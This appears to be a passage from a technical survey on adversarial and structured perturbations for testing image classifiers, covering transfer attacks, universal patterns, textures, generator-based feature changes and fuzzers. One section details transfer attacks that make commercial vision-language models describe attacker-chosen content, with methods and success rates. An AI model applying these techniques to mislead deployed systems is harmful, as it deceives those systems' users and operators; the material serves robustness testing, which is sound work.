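$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon}\;\min_{\|n\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon_n} J(x+\delta+n,\, y)$$

If the target's loss surface resembles the source's but is slightly shifted, a perturbation on a narrow peak of the source's loss may miss the target's peak entirely, while one on a broad plateau will probably still cause high loss in the target.

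Attacks with varied inputs change the picture before computing the gradient. They apply random transformations Tᵢ, such as resizing, padding or shifting, and average the results:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(T_i(x_t),\, y)$$

A perturbation that works only at one exact position or scale then gains little. Zhang and colleagues used the same technique by resizing their jigsaw pattern during training. Transforming separate blocks of the picture works better than transforming the whole picture, at least in the versions shown here. The strongest attack in the table, OPS, combines many random transformations with random perturbations around the current picture.

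An ensemble attack combines the losses of several source networks, so a direction that raises the loss of only one network has less influence on the perturbation. When Wang, Ge and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks at once instead of using the momentum attack on ResNet50 alone, the success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin.

They also conclude that adapting each network's weight in the ensemble, or otherwise adjusting the gradients, works better than simple averaging. Their table hardly supports this, since simple averaging has a mean success rate of 66.8% over all the networks and defences tested, and the four methods they cite range from 59.7% to 67.1%.

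### Attacks on intermediate features

Some per-image attacks disturb a source network's layers as well as its final answer, much as the singular-vector method does for universal patterns. Zhou and colleagues add two terms to the usual classification loss J:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} J(x+\delta,y) + \lambda\sum_d \left\|T(f_d(x)) - T(f_d(x+\delta))\right\|_2 + \eta\sum_i \left|(w*\delta)_i\right|$$

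The first added term rewards a large change in the output f_d of each chosen layer d. The function T takes the square root of each activation's size and keeps its sign, so that a few large activations don't dominate. Zhou and colleagues argue that in a deep network the gradient of the final loss can become too small to guide the attack, but that the layer term still gives a useful direction.

The second added term slides a 3 × 3 averaging filter w over the perturbation and rewards a large response. This favours coarser patterns, in which neighbouring pixels change together. The reasoning is that convolutional filters smooth out fine noise layer by layer, so a fine pattern may vanish before it can affect the network's output.

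Their experiments also allow a direct comparison between per-image attacks and a universal pattern from the same source, Inception v3. The averages below are from their results for single networks at ε = 16. Lower accuracy means a stronger perturbation.

| Perturbation | Accuracy of Inception v3 | Average accuracy of four other networks | Average accuracy of four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
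| None | 96% | 94% | not reported |
| Random noise | 92% | 90% | not reported |
| One-step attack | 27% | 67% | 84% |
| Iterative attack | 0% | 70% | 88% |
| Iterative attack with momentum | 0% | 51% | 82% |
| Universal pattern | 52% | 52% | 75% |
| Layer and smoothing terms | 0% | 31% | 61% |

The universal pattern is by far the weakest attack on Inception v3, but it is no less effective on other networks. On those networks, it is much stronger than the plain iterative attack and about as strong as the momentum attack. The pattern has to work on thousands of pictures, so it can't exploit how one network responds to one picture and probably has less opportunity to overfit. The attack with layer and smoothing terms is still clearly stronger in every column.

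### A checkerboard against trained substitutes

Zhang and colleagues also tried patterns that nobody had optimised on any network. They added a checkerboard to ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.1, or 25.5 on the 0–255 scale, and measured the accuracy of eight networks. They compared the checkerboard with per-image attacks computed on substitutes, which are source networks trained specially for the attack. One substitute was trained on only a few pictures, using Li and Guo's best method, and another was trained on the full ImageNet training set.

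| Target network | Checkerboard | Substitute trained on few pictures | Substitute trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v2 | 2.3% | 16.3% | 27.0% |
| VGG-19 | 3.1% | 18.7% | 24.9% |
| DenseNet | 14.0% | 26.0% | 27.1% |
| PNASNet | 26.3% | 45.0% | 51.8% |
| ResNet | 32.6% | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Inception v3 | 34.5% | 33.6% | 51.1% |
| Wide ResNet | 39.3% | 33.1% | 33.9% |
| SENet | 50.5% | 42.3% | 43.7% |
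| Average | 25.3% | 31.2% | 36.2% |

Average accuracy was 67.3% with uniform random noise, 35.9% with horizontal lines, and 32.3% with vertical lines. The checkerboard lowered accuracy the most on average, though it was less effective than the first substitute on three networks and less effective than the second on another set of three. Its lead comes mostly from MobileNet, VGG-19, DenseNet and PNASNet.

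The large budget helps the checkerboard because neighbouring squares differ by 51 brightness levels, a contrast comparable to that of many real edges, so the pattern competes with the contents of the photograph. Coarse patterns also survive averaging. Over a block of 16 × 16 pixels inside one square, the average change remains 25.5, while independent random signs of the same size typically average out to 25.5/16, or about 1.6.

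A per-image attack gains less from a larger budget if it has overfitted to the network it was computed on. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed an iterative attack on ResNet50 and tested it on three newer networks. It fooled ResNet50 every time at ε = 4 and ε = 16, but quadrupling the budget raised the average success rate on the other networks only from 2.8% to 6.2%. Tsuzuku and Sato's single wave gained far more when its budget only doubled.

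A comparison at the same ε favours the checkerboard because broad patterns are more visible than fine ones. Some of the errors may come from the loss of visible detail. When Zhang and colleagues first removed fine detail from the photographs, while keeping the total change within the same ε, accuracy fell to 20.8% with the checkerboard and 48.1% with uniform noise.

The substitutes' attacks were also plain iterative attacks, which transfer badly. The checkerboard left Inception v3 with 34.5% accuracy at a budget of 25.5, while OPS left it with 1.3% at a budget of 16 in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. The 2021 result is good evidence that testers should include a pattern that takes little compute as a baseline, but a checkerboard no longer outperforms the best transfer attacks.

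### Searching for a texture with queries

A tester who can query the target can search for the best texture instead of using a random one. Four numbers, including the widths of the hills and the frequency of the bands, determine how Co and colleagues' Perlin noise looks. The search therefore has four dimensions, compared with 268,203 for a search over the pixels of a 299 × 299 colour picture.

Co and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the minimum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. Here the function g is the probability that the target gives to the correct label. After every query, the method updates a statistical model of g. For each untried setting z of the four numbers, the model gives a predicted value m(z) and an uncertainty s(z). The next query goes to the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best value so far:

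$$\text{EI}(z) = s(z)\left[\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma) + \varphi(\gamma)\right], \qquad \gamma = \frac{g_{\text{best}} - m(z)}{s(z)}$$

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the normal distribution. The formula gives higher values to settings where the model predicts a low probability for the correct label or is still very uncertain.

Co and colleagues compared borrowed structure with a bandit method, which estimates the target's gradient from its scores and can produce any pattern within the perturbation budget. They tested both on Inception v3 at ε = 16 and left out pictures that the network already mislabelled.

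| Method | Query limit per picture | Average queries per success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin noise, Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 7.0 | 91.6% |
| Perlin noise, Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 8.4 | 92.8% |
| Perlin noise, random settings | 1,000 | 36.3 | 91.6% |
| Bandit method | 100 | 29.0 | 36.7% |
| Bandit method | 1,000 | 224 | 73.6% |
| Bandit method | 10,000 | 888 | 96.9% |

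The texture reduces the number of queries more than the optimiser does. Random Perlin settings need about 24 times fewer queries than the bandit method with the highest limit, and Bayesian optimisation cuts the number by another factor of about five.

The averages leave out failed searches, so both methods appear to need fewer queries than they do. If every failed search used its full query limit, the Perlin search with a limit of 100 needed about 16 queries per success, and the bandit method with a limit of 10,000 needed about 1,200, still 75 times as many. But the Perlin search can find only the errors that Perlin textures cause, and raising its limit from 100 to 1,000 increased its success rate by only 1.2 percentage points.

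Co and colleagues also searched for a single texture that works on many pictures. Using only 50 pictures, they found a pattern that caused an error rate of 71.4% on 5,000 others, about as high as the best 2% of random Perlin patterns. The optimiser usually settled within 100 evaluations. Each evaluation submits all 50 pictures to the target, so the search usually took at most 5,000 submissions, after which the pattern could be applied to new pictures without further searching.

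Newer methods combine queries with a source network. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) uses the target to label 300 pictures similar to the one under test, then trains a small ResNet to imitate its answers. It computes a momentum attack on the small network and tries it on the target. If the attack fails, it adds the failed picture and its label to the training set, shrinks the search region, and starts again.

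This fooled ResNet50 on all 100 test pictures with about 490 queries when the target returned only labels. The largest change to any value averaged 39, compared with 46 to 141 for the query-only methods. When the target returned scores, the average was 31. These changes are visible and well above the 16 that Co and colleagues allowed. The ResNet50 in this test may be harder to fool than the older Inception v3, so the figures don't prove that Perlin noise would do better, but trying it first would take little effort.

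### Networks trained against gradient attacks

Co and colleagues tested their textures on two versions of Inception-ResNet v2, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training against gradient-based attacks. They counted the pictures for which at least one of 1,000 textures led to a wrong label.

| Perturbation, ε = 16 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 20.1% |
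| Random noise | 38.7% | 37.5% |
| Gabor noise | 81.1% | 72.7% |
| Perlin noise | 87.0% | 79.4% |

Adversarial training reduced the rates for both textures by only about 8 percentage points. It helped somewhat more against single patterns, lowering the error rate under the strongest Perlin pattern by about 12 points. But a tester who can try many textures still finds one that works on most pictures.

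Testing with only a plain gradient attack would make adversarial training look much more effective than testing with universal patterns does. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the iterative attack from Inception v3 left the ordinary Inception-ResNet v2 with 70.2% accuracy and an adversarially trained version with 93.9%, so by this measure the defence appears to have removed most of the problem. However, the universal pattern from Inception v3 left the adversarially trained network with 82.4%, and one from VGG-16 left it with 57.3%. That is lower than even the 63.8% left by the VGG-16 attack with layer and smoothing terms.

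Co and colleagues suspect that the gradient attacks used in training produced mostly fine patterns, so the network learned little about coarse ones. This would explain why wider Gabor stripes worked so much better on the adversarially trained network. Other experiments fit this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues added only the smoothing term to the iterative attack, accuracy fell on all four adversarially trained networks, but results on ordinary networks were mixed. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, blurring the gradient raised the momentum attack's success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, a defence that cleans the picture with an image generator, but lowered it from 28.1% to 19.0% against Swin, which had no defence.

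Coarse squares also work against other defences. Zhang and colleagues tested a checkerboard of 16 × 16 pixel squares at ε = 16 against three methods that clean or randomly resize the input to Inception v3. The error rates were 72.8%, 53.4% and 57.1%, compared with 70.4%, 45.4% and 43.2% for an earlier universal attack designed to get past defences.

Adversarial training protects against small perturbations. With direct access to the gradients and ε = 4, Wang, Zheng and colleagues fooled an ordinary ResNet50 on every picture, but they fooled an adversarially trained one on only 32.2%. A tester can infer little from that figure about textures at ε = 16, or from a low error rate under Perlin noise about gradient attacks. A test with one family of perturbations gives a lower limit on how often a network can fail, so a tester should combine at least one coarse pattern with a strong gradient-based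 attack.

### Transfer attacks in 2025 and 2026

The success rates near 100% in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues depend on the noise budget of ε = 16. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested seven attacks on one convolutional network and two transformers, using only pictures that all the networks labelled correctly without noise. OPS again did best, averaging 71.9% success at ε = 16. At ε = 4, its average fell to 14.3%, although it still fooled its own source, ResNet50, on 96.4% of the pictures. Success also depends on the source network. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks from two transformers worked much better than those from convolutional networks on targets that use neither convolution nor attention.

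For commercial vision-language models, researchers mostly pursue the harder goal of making the model describe something the attacker chooses. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, start with two photographs, the second of which shows the desired content. Over 300 steps with ε = 16, they change the first photograph so that its features in five open networks resemble those of the second. They match the features of the whole picture and those of small regions, which they group into ten clusters. At every step they vary the picture's brightness and colour balance, and they give more weight to the networks on which the match is improving faster.

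The commercial model then describes both pictures, and the attack counts as a success if another model, GPT-4o, rates the similarity of the descriptions at 0.5 or more. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tried 1,000 pairs of photographs on each of five models:

| Target model | Best result of two earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
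| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The new attack's average success rate is 66.7%. This is probably fairer than the 85.5% that Jia and colleagues got on six older commercial models, because they chose the method's settings using small tests on those same models. The techniques that reduce overfitting on image classifiers also matter here. On the older models, success fell from 85.5% to 67.5% without the changes in brightness and colour, and to 80.0% with equal weights for the source networks. Simple defences helped only partly. JPEG compression lowered the rate to 80.3%, and a 3 × 3 median filter to 60.5%.

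Commercial models are still harder targets than open ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes this to a larger gap between source and target. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) finds small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models, but newer models are not always more robust. In Jia and colleagues' tests, an earlier attack called MPCAttack succeeded on 45.3% of pairs with GPT-5.5 and on 25.0% to 31.5% with the GPT-5.6 models. However, its success rate was higher with Gemini 3.7 Flash (71.3%) than with Gemini 3.5 Flash (67.3%).

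Spatial frequency matters for these attacks as well. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses frequencies to suppress noise specific to the source networks, and reports success rates 10.0% and 12.3% higher than the best earlier method on two Claude models. None of these attacks is a fixed texture, because the goal is to make a model describe a chosen object, which a fixed texture can't do. A separate, inexpensive experiment could test whether a checkerboard or Perlin noise makes current commercial models misdescribe pictures more often than random noise does.

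The table below compares the options for a tester. The strengths come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Perturbation | Access needed | Cost | Strength | Kind of failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own gradients | Target's weights | About ten passes per picture | 100% on an ordinary ResNet50 at ε = 4 | Errors very close to a given picture, often specific to that picture and network |
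| Per-image gradients from a source | One or more source networks | 10 to 300 steps per picture, often on several copies | 18% to 99% on Inception v3 at ε = 16; at most 14% on newer networks at ε = 4 | Errors that source and target share; can aim at a chosen description |
| Universal pattern from a source | A source network and usually some pictures | A minute to several hours once, then one addition per picture | Leaves other networks with about 52% accuracy at ε = 16 | Responses to a pattern that occur on many pictures and several networks |
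| Texture chosen with queries | Target's scores | About 16 queries per success, including failures | 92% on Inception v3 at ε = 16 | The textures that a particular picture's label can't withstand |
| Fixed texture or checkerboard | None | One addition per picture | Median error rate of 58% on Inception v3 at ε = 16; average of 75% on eight networks at ε = 25.5 | General sensitivity to coarse patterns, including in some networks trained against gradient attacks |

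## Can feature visualisations and generative networks supply the noise?

The deeper layers of a network respond to fur, eyes, wheels and other patterns richer than stripes and edges. A tester can extract these patterns as pictures, called feature visualisations, or change them directly inside a network that generates images. Mixing feature visualisations into the training pictures makes networks more robust, but there is little direct evidence of how well they work as test noise. Image generators have exposed faults that faint pixel changes can't reveal. However, some of the altered pictures no longer show the object named by the original label.

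### Making a feature visualisation

A feature visualisation is an image that strongly excites one part of a network, usually a single channel. The procedure starts from random noise or a plain image and repeatedly moves every pixel value in the direction that raises the channel's mean activation aₖ, with step size η:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a_k(x)$$

In the tutorial *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, ten such steps turn a random 300 × 300 image into a visible pattern. The tutorial also recreates a picture from OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of feature visualisations. The two versions differ in detail but clearly show the same feature.

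Fast Feature Fool and GD-UAP work much like feature visualisation, except that they excite whole layers at once and limit the pattern to ε = 10. A feature visualisation usually targets one channel and can use the full range of brightness. The two methods' transfer rates are therefore probably the best available guide to how feature visualisations would perform as faint noise.

### Mixing feature visualisations into training pictures

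Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, use feature visualisations at much greater strength. They collected 4,700 of them from the early layers of several convolutional networks, along with 14,230 fractals, which are intricate patterns that repeat at many scales. PixMix first gives each training photograph a 50% chance of a standard alteration, such as a rotation. It then runs between zero and four rounds of mixing. Each round takes either a newly altered copy of the photograph or a picture from the collection, with equal probability, and combines it with the current picture by addition or multiplication. Apart from some rescaling, the two operations are

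$$x \leftarrow a\,x + b\,m \qquad \text{or} \qquad x \leftarrow x^a\, m^b$$

Here m is the picture to mix in. PixMix draws the weights a and b at random, and they needn't add up to 1. With both weights at 0.5 and brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, mixing a pixel of 0.8 with one of 0.2 gives 0.5 by addition and 0.4 by multiplication. A black pixel in m halves the photograph's brightness under addition but turns the result black under multiplication. About 61% of training pictures end up containing a fractal or feature visualisation. The network must still learn the photograph's original label, because the added pictures don't belong to any class.

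The main test uses 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, PixMix reduced the average error from 50.0% to 30.5%. AugMix, an earlier method that mixes only altered copies of the photograph, reached 35.4%. On ImageNet, where a score of 100 equals AlexNet's error, PixMix lowered the score from 78.2 to 65.8.

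A second set of ImageNet corruptions includes several of the patterns that testers use as structured noise:

| Corruption | Error with ordinary training | Error with PixMix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 22.6% |
| Concentric sine waves | 86% | 48% |
| Waves of a single frequency | 80% | 47% |
| Checkerboard | 55% | 48% |
| Perlin noise | 41% | 37% |

If the early-layer visualisations contain many stripes, that would explain the large gains against waves. PixMix helped much less against Perlin noise and gave almost no protection against gradient-based attacks. With a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-100, the error rate fell only from 96.8% to 92.9%.

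### Do the feature visualisations matter?

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues replaced the collection with other kinds of picture and repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment:

| Pictures mixed into the training photographs | Average error on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images from StyleGAN, an image generator | 37.3% |
| Overlapping random squares | 36.2% |
| Random images with photograph-like frequencies and colours | 36.1% |
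| Other photographs | 34.5% |
| Altered copies of the same photograph only | 34.1% |
| Black-and-white fractals | 33.9% |
| Colour fractals | 32.3% |
| Feature visualisations | 30.3% |
| Colour fractals and feature visualisations | 30.5% |

Feature visualisations did best, but most of the improvement came from the mixing procedure. Mixing a photograph only with altered copies of itself lowered the error from 50.0% to 34.1%, and adding feature visualisations lowered it by another 3.8 points. The content of the pictures still matters, since three kinds of synthetic image did worse than using no outside pictures. One of these had photograph-like frequencies, which suggests that such frequencies aren't enough to make an image useful. However, its frequencies didn't match those of the feature visualisations, so it wasn't a phase-scrambled control for them.

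The choice of source network for the visualisations seems to matter little, which fits the evidence that convolutional networks share many of their early features. In one variant, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues computed the visualisations from the network they were training, as it trained. The error was 31.4%, slightly worse than with visualisations from other networks. On ImageNet, visualisations from ResNets alone gave a ResNet-50 a score of 64.3, compared with 68.2 for fractals alone and 65.8 for the full collection.

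PixMix shows that feature visualisations are useful for training, which is weaker evidence that they are useful for testing. Its experiments measure how well a network handles other corruptions after training, not how often a feature visualisation changes an ordinary network's answers, and noise can help in training without causing many errors. The gains also may not depend on features. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared PixMix with other ways of altering training pictures. Every method that kept some altered pictures close to the originals improved overall robustness, while one that kept none close did not.

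A simple, direct test would be to scale the 4,700 visualisations to a fixed budget, add them to the inputs of a network that hasn't trained on them, and compare the fooling rate with that of random noise of the same size.

### DeepAugment

An image-to-image network takes in a picture and returns another, such as a sharper version. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) use a method called DeepAugment, which deliberately damages two such networks and trains classifiers on their distorted output. One network, EDSR, enlarges pictures and fills in detail, and the other, CAE, compresses pictures and reconstructs them. DeepAugment sets some weights to zero, reverses the signs of others or rearranges them, and makes similar changes to the activations at random layers. The resulting perturbation follows the content of the photograph, as it does with Warnecke and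 Rieck's learned filters, but DeepAugment passes the photograph through a whole network instead of one small filter.

| Networks that distort the training pictures | Score on ImageNet corruptions | Error on drawings, toys and other artistic versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 63.9% |
| EDSR | 64.0 | 60.3% |
| CAE | 67.0 | 58.5% |
| EDSR and CAE | 60.4 | 57.8% |
| Untrained networks with random weights | not reported | 57.6% |
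| All three | not reported | 56.0% |

On artistic versions, the untrained networks worked as well as the two trained ones combined, so the benefit there doesn't depend on learned features. Learned features do seem to help with corruptions. In the PixMix experiments, untrained networks lowered the ImageNet corruption score from 78.2 to 71.6, while the trained EDSR network lowered it to 65.4, about twice the improvement.

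DeepAugment doesn't help with every kind of change. When a classifier trained on North American shop fronts had to label French ones, DeepAugment raised its error from 56.7% to 59.1%. This result again comes from using the distorted pictures for training. Before using them as tests, someone would need to check that people can still recognise the objects. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues offer example pictures as evidence that they can.

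### Changing features inside an image generator

BigGAN is an image generator that turns a label and a list of random numbers into a picture. Its early layers mostly control the objects and their layout, and its later layers control materials, edges and colours. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, add perturbations to the generator's activations instead of to the pixels. If oᵢ is the output of layer gᵢ, the perturbed generator computes

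$$o_i = g_i(o_{i-1}) + p_i$$

A small perturbation pᵢ in an early layer can move a dog or put clouds in the sky, which changes thousands of pixels in a coordinated way. Dunn and colleagues changed only the first six of the generator's 18 layers. To choose the perturbations, they followed the classifier's gradient back through the generator until the classifier confidently gave the wrong label they had chosen. This took about 0.8 minutes per picture. The generator supplies the features, but choosing among them requires white-box access to a classifier.

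To test whether the method reveals real faults, Dunn and colleagues retrained classifiers on small, biased sets of pictures, so that each used an irrelevant feature to tell two classes apart. One learned to classify a building as a palace under a clear sky and as a castle under a cloudy one. For each fault, they generated 200 failing pictures, half in each direction between the two classes, and counted how many visibly showed the expected change.

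| Injected fault | First label to second | Second label to first |
|---|---|---|
| Alp if colours are strong, volcano if they are dull | 94% | 88% |
| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if it is cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Wolf if on snow, husky if on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Orange if leaves are present, lemon if not | 69% | 11% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if switched off | 48% | 32% |
| German shepherd if tongue is in, golden retriever if out | 25% | 34% |
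| Screwdriver if sloping down, ballpoint pen if sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug if handle is on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% |

The lemon figure is probably low because BigGAN rarely generates lemons with leaves. A generator can only supply changes it has learned to produce.

Dunn and colleagues put the corresponding rate for pixel-level tests at 0%. They inferred this figure rather than measuring it, reasoning that a change too faint to notice can't turn a clear sky cloudy. A pixel-level attack might still have changed the biased classifiers' labels, but nobody would have learned from looking at the noise that the sky was responsible. The percentages also lack a baseline from the same classifiers before the biased training. Even without that training, some palaces would presumably get cloudier skies when changed into "castles". Dunn and colleagues also judged the pictures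 themselves.

They then tested whether generated pictures that caused errors in EfficientNet-B4, an accurate convolutional network, also caused errors in two adversarially trained ResNet50s. The ResNet50s labelled 27% and 24% of these pictures correctly, compared with 56% and 53% of pictures from a pixel-level attack on EfficientNet-B4.

These accuracies make both kinds of test look stronger than they are, because adversarially trained networks make many mistakes on ordinary pictures. What appears to be the second of the two ResNet50s had an error rate of 46.2% on unaltered ImageNet photographs in the DeepAugment paper. Its normal accuracy is therefore about 54%, so the pixel-level attack had almost no effect on it, while the feature changes roughly halved its accuracy. (BigGAN's pictures may be easier or harder than photographs, so this is only approximate.)

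An earlier experiment suggests why the feature changes transferred so well to these targets. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, measured how much they had to change the generator's activations before a classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label. In the last six layers, which control fine detail, the average change needed was 7.4 for an ordinary ResNet50 and 141 and 102 for two adversarially trained ones. In the first six layers, which control coarser features, it was 89 for the ordinary network and 33 and 29 for the others. Adversarial training had made the networks much harder to fool with fine changes but about three times easier to fool with coarse ones.

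### Does the changed picture keep its label?

A large feature change, unlike a faint pixel change, can alter the correct label for an image. If the generator alters a palace enough, it becomes a castle, and "castle" is then the correct output for the classifier.

In the 2020 experiments, five people voted on what each picture showed, before and after the change. According to the 2021 paper, they judged that around 80% of the changed pictures still had the original label. The voters had already rejected about 28% of BigGAN's unchanged pictures (53 of every 192) because these didn't show the intended object. The 2021 tests had no such filter. If both rates carry over, only about 58% of those tests show the intended object before and after the change.

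That is enough to find faults, as Dunn and colleagues argue, because a person can look through the failures and discard the bad ones. The bad ones are a bigger problem for error rates, because some of the "errors" that the adversarially trained ResNet50s made on transferred pictures may have been correct descriptions of what the pictures had become.

The problem probably gets worse as classifiers improve. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, cite a human assessment in which pictures that caused failures were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was good. A good network makes fewer real mistakes, so larger changes are needed to alter its answer.

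Automated checks can measure whether a picture resembles the training data, but not whether its label still applies. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) therefore used 364 people to assess pictures from three types of generator, with two people judging each picture.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) change a single feature and then ask whether that feature should have affected the answer. Their framework, Detect, uses StyleGAN, which has 9,088 "style" channels that each tend to control one attribute, such as glasses, eyebrows or skin colour.

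Detect generates a picture and calculates how sensitive the classifier's score is to each channel. It keeps the channels the score is most sensitive to, up to 15 in each coarse or middle layer and five in each fine layer. It then changes each one separately by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the score. A vision-language model compares the pictures before and after, using a map of the differences, and decides whether the relevant attribute has changed. For a classifier that detects glasses, the relevant attribute is the glasses rather than, for example, the eyebrows.

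Detect calls an irrelevant feature spurious if changing it moves the classifier's score F for the class t by more than a threshold τ:

$$|F_t(x') - F_t(x)| > \tau$$

In the main experiments, τ was 40% of the original score. Unlike a fooling rate, this oracle can report a problem even when the predicted label stays the same. Editing a relevant feature may change the correct label, so Detect adjusts the edit until the image is close to the classifier's decision boundary, and the vision-language model relabels the image.

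Chen and colleagues tested two networks that detect glasses in photographs of faces. Their accuracy on ordinary test pictures was similar, at 99.70% for a ResNet50 and 99.17% for a vision transformer. But among the feature changes that strongly affected the score, 21% (86 of 415) were spurious for the ResNet50, compared with 67% (113 of 168) for the transformer. The ResNet50's spurious features included eyebrow height and clothing, while the transformer responded more to lighting and the width of the face.

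Some channels apparently counted as both relevant and spurious. Chen and colleagues selected 94 channels for the ResNet50 and 60 for the transformer, but the relevant and spurious channels add up to 104 and 95.

Chen and colleagues also compared a simplified version of Detect with Mimicry, an earlier method that blends the features of whole pictures. On glasses, the simplified Detect took 1.3 seconds per test, compared with 97 for Mimicry, and changed the picture about a third as much. But Mimicry came closer to the decision boundary for car detection.

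To check the vision-language models, Chen and colleagues collected 69 people's answers to 1,069 questions. Most of the models agreed with people about the new labels nearly as often as people agreed with one another. Deciding which attribute had changed was harder. Detect keeps the original label when a feature is judged spurious, so if that judgement is wrong, it can report a correct response as a fault.

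Detect works much worse without the classifier's gradients. Its black-box version changes all 9,088 channels one by one and records the scores, which takes 140 seconds per picture instead of about six. The channels it selected lowered the score by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.58 for the best gradient-based version. A tester could instead find sensitive features on a source network and try them on the target. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, and the differences between their two networks suggest that many spurious features wouldn't transfer.

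### Feature-level adversaries

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, use BigGAN to draw a small patch that they paste into photographs. The patch covers a sixteenth of the picture, and there is no limit on how much it changes the pixels underneath. They adjust a perturbation δ to the generator's activations to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\right]$$

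A is the photograph x with the patch pasted at a random location l, under random transformations t such as blur or rotation. C is the classifier, and L is small when C gives the chosen label. The last term discourages fine patterns and can reward a patch for looking like a realistic object of some other class. The patch is a universal perturbation because it has to work on many photographs and in many positions.

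Most of the photograph remains intact, so the main threat to validity is a patch that simply shows the target class. Casper and colleagues kept only patches that the classifier didn't assign to that class when tested on the patch alone. They also tried pasting in small photographs of the target class, but the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.0024, so a picture of the right object isn't enough to make a patch work. They judged the disguises themselves and used the confidence of another network, Inception v3, as a stand-in for human ratings of realism. They acknowledge that some disguises are imperfect. One patch looks like a crane but has some of the colours and patterns of its target class, a pufferfish.

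The patches also work in the physical world. Casper and colleagues printed the best 10 of 100 and photographed them beside nine everyday objects. The average confidence in the target class was 0.31, more than half of what the patches achieved digitally.

The patches can also suggest faults that a person can understand. Those designed to make a ResNet50 mistake bees for flies contained colourful circles, so Casper and colleagues pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's answer changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence. Feature visualisations of the "fly" class contained little that resembled a traffic light. Unlike the patches, which show what changes the answer for a particular kind of photograph, feature visualisations show what activates a class in general.

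For a black-box test, Casper and colleagues computed patches on seven source networks, including VGG-19, Inception v3 and a vision transformer, and tried them on an ordinary ResNet50. Many failed, but "a sizable fraction" gave the target class an average confidence above 0.1. This is far higher than the photographs of the target class achieved, though it could mean that a patch succeeds on only about one photograph in ten. Two of the source networks were adversarially trained ResNet50s, so the attack had already used the target's architecture.

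Casper and colleagues show the best five of 64 attempts for each of two patch types and don't report how often the patches caused other wrong labels. A tester who would accept any error might do considerably better. A tester who can query the target network could also make dozens of patches on source networks and keep the few that transfer.

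## How does a fuzzer use transferred perturbations?

A fuzzer can automate the search for perturbations that transfer. It takes its mutations from source networks, so it doesn't need the target's gradients. Most published fuzzers also monitor the target's neurons to guide the search. A tester who can't see inside the target can't do this, but the evidence that monitoring helps find faults is weak.

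### The fuzzing loop

Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the loop that most fuzzers for neural networks follow. The fuzzer keeps a collection of pictures and gives each one an energy, a number for how promising it is. It draws a seed x with a probability proportional to its energy, moves it by a step η in a direction d, and clips the result to the allowed range:

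$$\tilde{x} = \text{clip}(x + \eta\, d)$$

The direction can be random or follow a gradient, and a transferred pattern can take its place without any other change to the loop. The fuzzer then runs the network on the new picture. It sets v to 1 if the answer is wrong, and q to 1 if the network did something new, such as activating a neuron that had stayed inactive on all earlier pictures. If either is 1, the picture joins the collection with energy

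$$e = \alpha q + \beta v$$

where α and β are the rewards for new behaviour and for errors. The fuzzer also saves the errors in a separate list.

Older fuzzers run one picture at a time, which wastes most of a graphics card's capacity. Zhang and Sui run many at once and report up to 40 times as many inputs and four times as many errors in the same time. If both figures describe similar tests, most of the extra inputs exposed no additional errors.

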